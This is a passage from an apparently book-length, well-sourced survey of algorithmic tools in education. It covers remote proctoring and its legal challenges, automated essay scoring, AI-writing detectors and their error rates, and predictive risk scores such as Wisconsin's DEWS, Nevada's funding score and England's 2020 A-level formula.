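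A student who sued Proctorio had relied on a study that tested the company's face detection and found racial bias. Proctorio replies that none of the study's photographs came from a webcam, that the auditing firm BABL AI found the study's foundation "not appropriate", and that the student has since acknowledged that the data were unrepresentative. The criticism is reasonable, because error rates on other kinds of photographs may not carry over to exams. It doesn't apply to the Louisville study, which used real exam recordings, though from a competitor's product. Proctorio also gives no error rates by skin tone, so its reply weakens the evidence of bias but doesn't show that the software is fair.

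The same software led to a complaint in the Netherlands by Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). She said that Proctorio had trouble finding her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself to take her exams. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding rulings on discrimination, decided that she had presented enough evidence to suspect discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. In October 2023 the institute concluded that VU had disproved discrimination by the software, but it criticized how the university had handled her complaint. Shifting the burden of proof matters for students because only the university and its vendor have the logs that could settle the question.

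### What students with disabilities report

In the most recent study of students' experiences, Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 US students who had official disability accommodations for exams, such as extra time. Many had anxiety disorders or other psychological disabilities.

One student used a screen magnifier and leaned toward the screen to see better. The software flagged both, and a live proctor ended her exam halfway through because she had reached the limit on flags. She explained why she was moving, but the proctor said they were only following procedure. She was able to retake the exam with a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less. The university had approved her accommodations, but neither the software nor the first proctor took them into account.

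Another student needed to change a wet diaper but found no way to contact the proctor, so she finished the exam without changing it. A blind student could not tell whether the testing center had cameras.

To avoid flags, students also sat still, stared at the screen or hurried to finish, and seven said their concentration suffered. Sitting still is especially hard for students who make repeated movements because of autism or ADHD. One described trying to stay still while her hands flapped and her feet moved, and worrying that whoever was watching thought she was "crazy". Citron and Solove would call this a chilling effect, because people give up harmless behavior for fear of how an observer will read it.

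Most participants still accepted some monitoring as necessary to prevent cheating or to let them work from home. One man said he had agreed to it "as part of the deal". One student persuaded her disability office to let her take exams without video. Fourteen of the 16 participants named information they would feel vulnerable sharing, most often views of their homes, and several asked how long the vendor kept the recordings and who could see them.

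The study's sixteen interviews can show how a problem arises but not how common it is, and they included no students without disabilities for comparison. An earlier study suggests that the worry is more widespread. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 undergraduates who had taken exams through Proctorio and found anxiety and fear of being wrongly flagged. About 75% of the Twente students called Proctorio suitable for remote exams, but they had less to fear because they had volunteered, attended a session about their privacy and risked no grade.

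Kwapisz and colleagues recommend clear signals of when someone is watching or recording, software that works with accessibility tools, and calming exercises during exams. The first two would address problems the students described. It is unclear whether calming exercises would help students who are anxious because of the camera.

### Ogletree v. Cleveland State University

A chemistry student named Ogletree sued Cleveland State over a February 2021 room scan. Most classes were remote because of the pandemic, and Ogletree's health problems ruled out coming to campus. In January, Ogletree had objected to a syllabus rule that let proctors ask to see students' surroundings, and the professor had removed it. But about two hours before an exam, the university's testing office announced that the proctor would check the room. Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were lying around and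 there was no time to put them away.

The scan of Ogletree's bedroom lasted less than a minute, and the proctor said she saw no tax documents. Other students taking the exam could see such scans, and the vendor kept the recording. No student had ever refused her a scan, but the proctor testified that if one did, she would let the student take the exam and notify the professor.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which includes state universities. J. Philip Calabrese, the federal trial judge in Ohio who heard the case, first had to decide whether the scan was a search. Cleveland State argued that room scans were routine, that the technology was in general use, and that students controlled where they pointed the camera. It also relied on *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a caseworker's visit to a welfare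 recipient's home was not a search.

Calabrese rejected these arguments in August 2022. He reasoned that although people may own webcams, nobody can use one to look into a stranger's bedroom without consent. He read *Wyman* as applying only to conditions on welfare benefits. He also found the university's policy importantly different because it left scans to the discretion of professors and proctors and didn't say what would happen to students who refused.

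The judge then asked whether the search was reasonable, which meant weighing four factors:

- The privacy interest was strong, because the scan reached into a home.
- The intrusion was brief, but the late notice, uneven policy and lack of alternatives counted against the university.
- The university had a legitimate interest in fair exams.
- It offered little evidence that scans worked.

On balance, he found the scan unconstitutional. The Twente experiment supports his doubts about effectiveness, because staff there found that students often moved the camera too fast for a clear picture or failed to show their desks.

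In December 2022 Calabrese prohibited the university from scanning Ogletree's room without consent or a reasonable alternative, but he refused to extend the order to other students. *Big Update*, from the academic cheating newsletter The Cheat Sheet, says the press wrongly reported a ban on room scans. It suggests that the university might have won if it had required a scan for every remote test. A uniform rule would have addressed the judge's criticism of uneven enforcement, but not his points about the privacy of the home or the lack of evidence that scans work.

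After the August ruling, the university changed its policy and appealed. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, closed the case on December 4, 2023, but its docket summary gives no outcome. The district court's decision does not bind other courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* points out that the ruling depended partly on Cleveland State being a public institution. The Fourth Amendment does not generally restrict private universities. Calabrese also noted that schoolchildren have weaker privacy rights against their schools than adult students do.

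### The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act

In Illinois, students at private universities can rely on a different law, the state's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which also featured in the lawsuit against HireVue. It covers data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting this data, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written consent. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data.

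The Act lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. Federal courts require a concrete harm under *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*. Since 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company, but claims by 10,000 students at one university would still total $10 million at $1,000 each.

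Students sued Respondus, alleging that its exam software had collected their biometric data unlawfully. The company fought the class action for more than two years and then settled. In *BIPA Settlement*, a message to its customers, Respondus says that it did not violate the Biometric Information Privacy Act and that Respondus Monitor never stored biometric information on its servers or elsewhere. It attributes the settlement to its insurers, inconvenience for customers and more than $1 million in legal costs.

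The case ended before a court examined the merits, so it did not settle which side's account was correct. The denial about storage also leaves part of the question open, because BIPA regulates collecting biometric data as well as keeping it. Software that measured a face and immediately deleted the measurements could still break the law if the student had not agreed.

Respondus says that nearly a dozen of its university customers were also sued, and that courts dismissed many of those cases. Several private universities avoided liability because BIPA exempts financial institutions that follow a federal privacy law, and judges accepted that this exemption can cover universities that handle student loans. BIPA also exempts most public universities because they are state agencies. A student's protection may therefore depend more on whether her university is public or private, and whether it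 handles student loans, than on how the software uses her facial data.

Proctorio also faced a BIPA lawsuit. The company reports that the case was dismissed after the other side inspected its source code and found no evidence that it collected biometric information. Proctorio says it only detects faces and does not match them to identities. EPIC objected to this distinction in 2020, as it had with HireVue. Whether a detector falls under BIPA is a separate question that depends on whether it scans the geometry of a face or only registers that a face is present.

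### The February 2025 California bar exam

A remote exam can also harm honest candidates when the technology fails. In February 2025 California introduced a new bar exam that most applicants could take remotely. Many reported that the platform crashed, froze or disconnected them during the exam. The state supreme court ordered the bar to return to in-person testing for the July exam.

The State Bar of California sued its exam vendor, Meazure Learning, formed when ProctorU merged with another testing firm. The bar accused Meazure of overselling its ability to run a largely remote exam for thousands of people. California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. State Bar Settles Suit Against Exam Vendor for $5.25M* (2026) reports that Meazure will pay $5.25 million and waive $1.36 million in unpaid invoices to settle the suit. The settlement resolves the bar's own claims, so the money goes to the bar, which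 chose the vendor, and not to the applicants who had to take the exam on its platform.

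## Software that grades essays or judges who wrote them

Proctoring software assesses how a student behaves during an exam. Other tools assess the writing she hands in, either to grade it or to estimate whether a chatbot wrote it.

### How software grades an essay

The oldest grading systems count features of the text. In the 1960s, the American researcher Ellis Page predicted teachers' grades from measures such as essay length and average word length, using a regression like the one that scores interview answers. Length helps predict grades because students with more to say usually write more, but a student who knows this can gain points by padding.

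Newer engines also measure content. Texas grades its state tests, known as STAAR, with an engine made by Cambium Assessment. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine combines measures of grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety with features that represent meaning. Two people mark each training essay. Cambium trains one model to predict each marker's scores and then combines the predictions.

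A language model can apply a written marking guide instead. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used this method to grade essays by applicants to an American master's program in public policy. An essay earned 5 points for grammar if it had at most one surface error and 1 point if it had 11 or more. The other six criteria included clarity, voice and commitment to public service. Five admissions officers rated some of the essays, and the researchers weighted the criteria to match those ratings. The software's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers'. A student can understand such a guide more easily than hundreds of learned weights, but it doesn't explain why the model gave one essay more points for "voice" than another.

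### Agreement with human markers

An essay has no objectively correct grade, so developers compare the software's grades with people's. Exact agreement is the share of essays that both grade the same. It treats a one-point difference and a six-point difference alike, so developers also use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − *D* / *E*

*D* is the average squared difference between the software's grades and the person's. *E* is what that average would be if the same grades were paired at random. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

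Suppose a person grades four essays 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the software gives them 0, 2, 4 and 4, *D* is 1 and *E* is 8, so QWK is 0.875. If it gives them 0, 2, 4 and 0, *D* is 9 and *E* is 10, so QWK is 0.1. Exact agreement is 75% in both cases, although giving the best essay a 0 is a far worse mistake than giving it a 4.

In spring 2024, Texas checked its essay-scoring engine by having people mark a random sample of about 288,000 essays. Agreement between the software and human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the school grade and whether the score was for ideas or language conventions. The state's education agency requires at least 0.7. The software's score matched the human score exactly for 49% to 61% of essays and differed by two or more points for 7% to 13%, on scales that run to 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions. On the shorter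 scale that individual markers use, two people gave the same score to between 60% and 74% of essays, and the engine's models matched a person about as often.

Scoring software that agrees with human graders on average may still score rare kinds of essays badly because it has seen few of them. A former Texas grader told The Austin Chronicle that students could once get full credit for a fantasy narrative, and doubted that a machine would understand one.

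### Texas and Massachusetts

Texas has used software to grade most written answers since December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported expected savings of $15 million to $20 million a year. The state later told The Austin Chronicle that it had saved about $9.8 million and hired almost 10,000 fewer human graders.

In spring 2024 the engine scored 9.7 million answers in the reading and language arts tests, and for 72% of them its score was final. People scored the rest, which included a random tenth, answers the engine scored with low confidence, and answers with unusual vocabulary or score patterns. The engine also gave an automatic zero to about one essay in ten, mostly because it had fewer than nine words or copied most of its text from the test. These essays did not go to a person for scoring.

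School districts can ask for a human to rescore a test. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, Dallas had 4,600 tests rescored in 2024, and about 44% received higher scores. That share is not the engine's error rate, because the district chose which tests to send, and a second reader would often have disagreed with a human marker too. In Arlington, rescoring raised the results of 38 schools, and some schools' state ratings rose by a whole letter grade.

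Dallas limited its rescoring requests because it had to pay $50 for each test whose score did not rise. At that price, the scores that did not rise in 2024 would have cost about $129,000. A poorer district might leave similar errors uncorrected.

In 2025 a technical fault in the software that grades essays on the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS) led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that students' scores did not fit their essays. A district official reread three of the essays. Two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two, and she raised the third from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated, and the state corrected scores in 145 districts.

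People also score 10% of Massachusetts essays as a check. If the state picked these at random, they would have included about 140 of the faulty scores, but an error in one essay out of 500 hardly changes the average agreement between human and software scores. The teacher could find the error by comparing individual scores with the essays. Massachusetts gives schools preliminary results so that they can make this comparison, and the correction depended on someone doing so.

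Students' answers can also become training data. Cambium used about 50,000 essays from the spring 2024 test to retrain and check the Texas engine.

### Perplexity and plain prose

Many early detectors of AI-written text relied on how predictable the words were. A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so another language model can predict much of its text. Perplexity measures this predictability:

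perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁))

*N* is the number of words, and *P* is the probability that a language model assigns to each word, given the words before it. More predictable text has lower perplexity.

Suppose an AI detector uses a language model to score how two students complete a sentence that begins "Education is". One writes "very important for everyone", and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for a perplexity of 2.8. The other writes "a ladder missing rungs", with probabilities of 0.25, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, for a perplexity of 14.1. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) Perplexity is higher when the words are less expected, so if the detector flags text scoring below 8, it would label the first phrase AI-written. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and choose common words,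 as a chatbot does, so it may wrongly flag their work.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth graders. The detectors were nearly always right about the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Liang's later dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), adds that 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native.

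The TOEFL candidates were older than the eighth graders and wrote on other topics, so the essays differed in more than the writers' first language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that learners' essays had higher perplexity than those of native-speaking schoolchildren. A limited vocabulary lowers perplexity, but grammar mistakes raise it because a language model assigns them low probability. The mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has many word endings to get wrong. The researchers tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers.

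### How often current detectors are wrong

The leading commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. Some no longer use perplexity. Pangram's developers, for example, train it on large collections of human and AI-written text, and retrain it on human texts that it misclassified as AI-written.

To measure false positives, researchers need texts that are almost certainly human, so they usually choose writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The research institute Epoch AI used 495 passages by established authors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues used 306 abstracts of research papers in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Isley and colleagues used essays by students who applied to the master's program between 2020 and 2022. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*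 (2026) reports a test of Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts.

| Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Wrongly flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 495 passages | 0 | 0 |
| Karr and colleagues, 306 abstracts | 0 | 0 |
| Isley and colleagues, students with at least one essay flagged | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| *Large Language Model Turnover*, 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | Not tested |

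Isley and colleagues ran the test closest to what students face, and found no higher rate for international students or for those who had taken an English test. The 61% from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about these two products today. There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors misclassify autistic writing as AI.

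Other tools make more mistakes. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's human passages (4%), 16 of them fiction. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free model called RoBERTa on 1,992 human texts and their AI-written counterparts. They suggest that an institution decide how many false positives it will tolerate, then adjust each detector's threshold to stay within that limit. Only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text. RoBERTa misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's 2025 summary of the study.

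Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others. One of the researchers works for the editing service, and the study included none of the commercial products. Still, it shows that an instructor can't assume a free detector is as accurate as Pangram.

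None of these tests covered Turnitin, which many universities already use to check for plagiarism. Turnitin says that its false-positive rate is below 1% for documents in which it finds more than 20% AI writing, and that it checked this figure on 800,000 papers written before GPT (Campus Technology, *Turnitin*, 2023). For single sentences the rate is about 4%, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work*. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg test the service. The company told Times Higher Education that it does not report scores under 20% and accepts missing some AI text to avoid unfounded accusations (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*).

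Small differences in these rates matter at the scale of a university. If 10,000 students each submit eight papers that they wrote themselves, a 1% rate produces 800 wrongly flagged papers, while a 0.02% rate produces 16.

### Edited and disguised text

Detectors have more trouble with essays that students write and then polish with AI. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the polished recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model was free to do more than correct grammar, so these flags were not simply false positives. But some institutions allow AI editing, and a detector's score does not show whether the ideas were the student's own.

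The researchers then ran the texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-written versions. These results suggest that a student who openly polishes her own draft is more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write the whole essay and then disguises it. However, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught text altered by another humanizer, StealthGPT.

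Students may be able to disguise AI-written text without a separate product. When Epoch AI gave language models five samples of an author's writing and asked them to imitate it, the three commercial detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific texts. A student could supply samples of her own writing. The fact that a detector didn't flag an essay is therefore weak evidence that the student worked alone.

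### The case for detecting AI use

Universities argue that undetected AI use harms honest students, who compete for the same grades and places. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the students who applied in the 2025 admissions cycle, although all of them had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. The study also found that essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity.

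The program did not use detection software, but students who submitted AI-written essays were still less likely to get in. Each such essay lowered the estimated chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or by 2.6 points when the researchers compared essays of similar quality. The gap suggests that the better prose in AI-written essays raised the chance of admission by about one point per essay, but readers' dislike of AI writing lowered it by more. The researchers adjusted for hundreds of characteristics but could not rule out other differences between the students.

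The readers were also much less accurate than the software. In an experiment with 50 human and 50 AI essays, GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that admissions officers thought were probably AI-written. Officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected than to others of similar quality and likely origin. A university that bans detectors may therefore leave honest students exposed to suspicions they never hear about and so cannot answer.

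### Accused students

In October 2025 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Staff had used Turnitin's AI detector. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs.

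The university called the figures substantially overstated. About a quarter of the referrals were dismissed after an investigation, and the university stopped using the detector in March 2025. The number of dismissals is a poor measure of how many accusations were wrong, because an innocent student without drafts or notes may also lose the case.

US courts have looked at whether a school had evidence beyond a detector's flag. In *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued after the school punished him for using AI in a history project. Turnitin had flagged the work, and the teacher also checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student spent about 52 minutes on it, compared with seven to nine hours for most classmates. Some of the books he cited did not exist. In November 2024 a federal magistrate judge refused to order the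 school to change his grade. In 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, a student it had punished over a paper that Turnitin flagged.

A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a label and a score. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* calls AI detection unsuitable for decisions about academic integrity. It relies on accuracy studies from 2023 that newer tools have made outdated, but even an accurate score gives the student no specific evidence to respond to.

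### Drafts and recordings as proof

Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions consider drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work alongside any flag. This is fairer than relying on a score alone, as the Hingham case shows, but it requires students to keep a record of how they write.

Moira Olmsted, a student whom Bloomberg interviewed, received a zero after a detector flagged her work. She is autistic and told her instructor that her writing style could seem formulaic. The university changed her grade, but she began recording her screen while she wrote and tracking her changes in Google Docs. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Leigh Burrell, a student in Houston, got a zero reversed after submitting 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes. For a later assignment, she recorded a 93-minute video of her screen.

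Such records reveal more than the finished essay does. A revision history shows when a student works, how fast she types, and what she wrote and then deleted. A screen recording may capture private messages. Australian Catholic University asked some accused students for their internet search histories, which can reveal an illness or a religion. A student who drafts on paper or dictates may look suspicious because her text appears in the document all at once.

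Checking an essay usually means sending it to a vendor. Turnitin keeps many submitted papers to compare with later ones. Four high school students sued its owner, and in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) a federal appeals court held that storing their papers was fair use under copyright law. The ruling did not address privacy, which may matter more than copyright to a student whose essay describes her family or health. Karr and colleagues advise institutions to check student-record and data protection law before uploading confidential work.

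Some teachers avoid both the detector and the log. Sarah Walker, who teaches English in Austin, had her students write a long research paper by hand and type it only at the end. This let her watch the work develop in class without sending drafts to a company, but handwriting is a barrier for some students with disabilities.

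## Grades and failure risks predicted from students' records

Some software uses a student's school record to predict outcomes such as whether she will graduate or what grade she would have received on a canceled exam. Essay graders and AI detectors instead assess something she has written.

### From a school record to a colored label

Schools use early-warning systems to find likely dropouts while there is still time to help them. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) cite a government survey in which more than half of US public schools had such a system by 2015. They studied Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's Department of Public Instruction ran from 2012 to 2023.

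Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used more than 40 items of data. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the student's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test scores from the previous year. The model also used the student's race, gender, family income and school, and facts about the school such as its size and share of non-white students.

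Each year the department trained new models on older students whose outcomes it already knew. To score eighth graders in 2020–21, it used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The models consisted of many decision trees. A tree might split the older students by whether they had missed more than 20 days of school, then split each group by test score, and so on. The same splits place a current student in one of the final groups. If 60 of the 100 older students in that group graduated on time, the tree gives her a score of 60. If two other trees give her 66 and 75, her average is 67.

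The department then compared the score with a threshold of 78.5, allowing a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. Students below about 75.5 were "high risk", those above about 81.5 were "low risk", and the rest were "moderate". The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that staff received a list of their students twice a year with a red, yellow or green label beside each name. Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, behavior, moves and tests in each student's profile. Missing more than 20 days, for example, counted as high risk on attendance.

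Counselors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The department recommended beginning with students labeled red and called the score a starting point for inquiry. But it didn't prescribe what schools should do next, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). So a student labeled red might get tutoring at one school and no help at another.

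### How often the labels were wrong

Perdomo and colleagues checked the predictions of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) for about 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk. DEWS was good at sorting students by risk, but most of those it labeled high risk still graduated on time. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade and labeled about 11% of them, or 7,150, high risk. At a graduation rate of 70%, about 5,000 of these would be false positives.

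The scores were also too low. About 80% of White students who scored around 35 graduated. This did little harm if a counselor used the scores only to rank students, but a counselor who read 35 as a 35% chance of graduating would have been far too pessimistic.

The errors differed by race. In a 2021 internal analysis obtained by The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, the department found that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found that the scores were more accurate for non-white students. A non-white student with an 80% chance of graduating scored about 60, while a white student with the same chance scored about 35, so the white student would have come first in the queue for help.

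These findings can both be true if the false-alarm rate means the share of eventual graduates who had a red label. Take 1,000 Black students, of whom 750 graduate on time, and 1,000 white students, of whom 940 do, which is close to the state's actual rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that DEWS labels 450 of the Black students red, of whom 300 graduate, and 60 of the white students, of whom 40 graduate. Two-thirds of the red labels are wrong in each group, but 40% of the Black graduates had one, compared with 4% of the white graduates.

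A high-risk label can help a student if it brings a tutor, but it may also do harm by lowering a teacher's expectations. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a Black student who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee was surprised to learn that an algorithm used race to predict students' futures. The student wanted the state to use the predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labeling children.

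### Whether the labels helped

Perdomo and colleagues tested the effect of the labels by comparing students just below a cut-off, who got a red label, with students just above it, who got a yellow one. The two groups hardly differed otherwise, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should come from the label and whatever the school did because of it.

Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off, a red label instead of a yellow one raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. A gain of nearly 5 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on students far below the cut-off, who may have needed help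 most. In an earlier randomized trial in 73 schools in the Midwest, early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

The researchers also asked whether the state needed to score each student individually. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income, then used each to pick the 11% of students it rated at greatest risk. Of those picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-based model. Wisconsin's districts are so divided by income that most of a student's risk can be predicted from her school. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

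Perdomo and colleagues conclude that choosing schools would work as well as choosing students. If help adds 5 percentage points to anyone's chance of graduating, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. But if help instead prevents one dropout in eight, it would prevent about five dropouts per 100 students in the first group and four in the second. A school-based system also overlooks struggling students at good schools. However, it needs no file on any child, and the state could use it to pay for things that can't be targeted at individual students, such as smaller classes. The researchers caution that the result may not hold in places with a very different mix of schools, such as New York City.

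Wisconsin withdrew the predictions on October 12, 2023. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention accuracy or race.

### Predicting who will finish college

Colleges use similar models to decide whom to advise, and sometimes whom to admit. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) built models from a national survey that followed students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models used 27 items that colleges commonly rely on, such as school grades, family background and race, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. Their predictions were correct about 77% of the time. This is a modest result, since predicting that everyone would earn a degree would have been correct for 72% of the white students.

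| Group | Graduates whom the model expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the model expected to graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

Which students these errors harm depends on how a college uses the predictions. If it rejected applicants predicted to fail, it would turn away 21% of the Hispanic students who would have graduated and 12% of the white students who would have. If it instead offered tutoring to those predicted to fail, it would leave out 65% of the white students who would not graduate and 28% of the Hispanic students who would not.

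As with résumés, deleting race from such models hardly helps, because other variables still act as proxies for it. Two earlier studies that Gándara and colleagues cite found that deleting race barely changed accuracy, and in one of them the gaps largely remained. Of the four techniques for reducing bias that Gándara and colleagues tried, the most effective was building a fairness limit into the training, which narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The students in the survey are now around 40, and the researchers did not test any product that colleges buy, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

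### Nevada's funding score

Nevada uses a risk score to allocate school funding. Infinite Campus, which runs the state's student record system, calculates a "GRAD score" for each student from about 70 data points, including attendance, behavior and academic performance. The score ranges from 50 to 150 and can change daily, and the company's founder compared it to a credit score (Education Week, 2024). Students in the lowest fifth on or around October 1 count as at risk. In fiscal year 2025 the state paid $9,414 for every student and an additional $3,294 (35%) for each at-risk student. Nevada was the first state to include a machine-learning score in its funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report for the state by Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025).

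Nevada had previously counted more than 240,000 students as at risk, The Nevada Independent reports. Under the new method, it counted 63,047 in 2022–23. That count leaves out English learners and students in special education, for whom schools receive other funding. At a Las Vegas charter school that serves many poor children, the number of students who qualified fell sharply, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*.

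An argument for the score is that 82% of Nevada's students qualify for free or reduced-price lunch, so that measure of poverty barely distinguishes between them. The score does identify struggling students, since 60% of the at-risk group were at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of the others. It marks 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students and 9% of white students as at risk. A gap like this raised fears of stigma in Wisconsin, but in Nevada each student marked as at risk also brings money to their school.

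The main practical problem is that students' at-risk status is unstable. Of the students who counted as at risk in 2022–23, 27% lost that status within a year because their scores had changed. If the state had used enrollment in certain public assistance programs instead, 12% would have lost it because their enrollment had changed. Washoe County's count of at-risk students fell by 36% in one year. The design also creates an awkward incentive, because a school that gets ten students above the cut-off by improving their attendance loses about $33,000 the next year.

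Tanner and colleagues compared the score with test results and poverty, but they assumed without testing that it predicts graduation accurately. The vendor's method is secret, which a state lawmaker has criticized. The inputs include immigrant status and changes of home address, according to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. Educate Nevada Now's *Finally, A Review of At-Risk* relays a report that the software rated a twelfth grader with straight A's as more at risk than a middle schooler. Without the formula, neither the campaign group nor the school can tell whether this was an error or reflected something else in the student's record.

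A subcommittee of the state education board was working on a new definition of "at-risk" in October 2025, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025). In November 2026 officials were still proposing changes to the wider funding formula, mainly to protect districts that are losing students, as Hernandez (2026) reports in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*

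### England's A-level algorithm

In March 2020 the UK government canceled that summer's school exams in England because of Covid-19. They included A levels, which students take at about 18 and which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had schools submit the grade each student would most likely have got and a ranking of the students in each subject. Since teachers tend to be generous, Ofqual also designed a formula to keep grades in line with earlier years. It published the method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020):

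*Pₖⱼ* = (1 − *rⱼ*)*Cₖⱼ* + *rⱼ*(*Cₖⱼ* + *qₖⱼ* − *pₖⱼ*)

For one subject,

- *Pₖⱼ* is the share of this year's class at school *j* that should get grade *k*.
- *Cₖⱼ* is the share of the school's students who got that grade from 2017 to 2019.
- *qₖⱼ* is the share of this year's class that would be expected to get it, judging by their GCSEs, the exams English students take at about 16.
- *pₖⱼ* is the same expectation for the school's 2017–2019 students.
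- *rⱼ* is the share of the class whose earlier results Ofqual could match to them.

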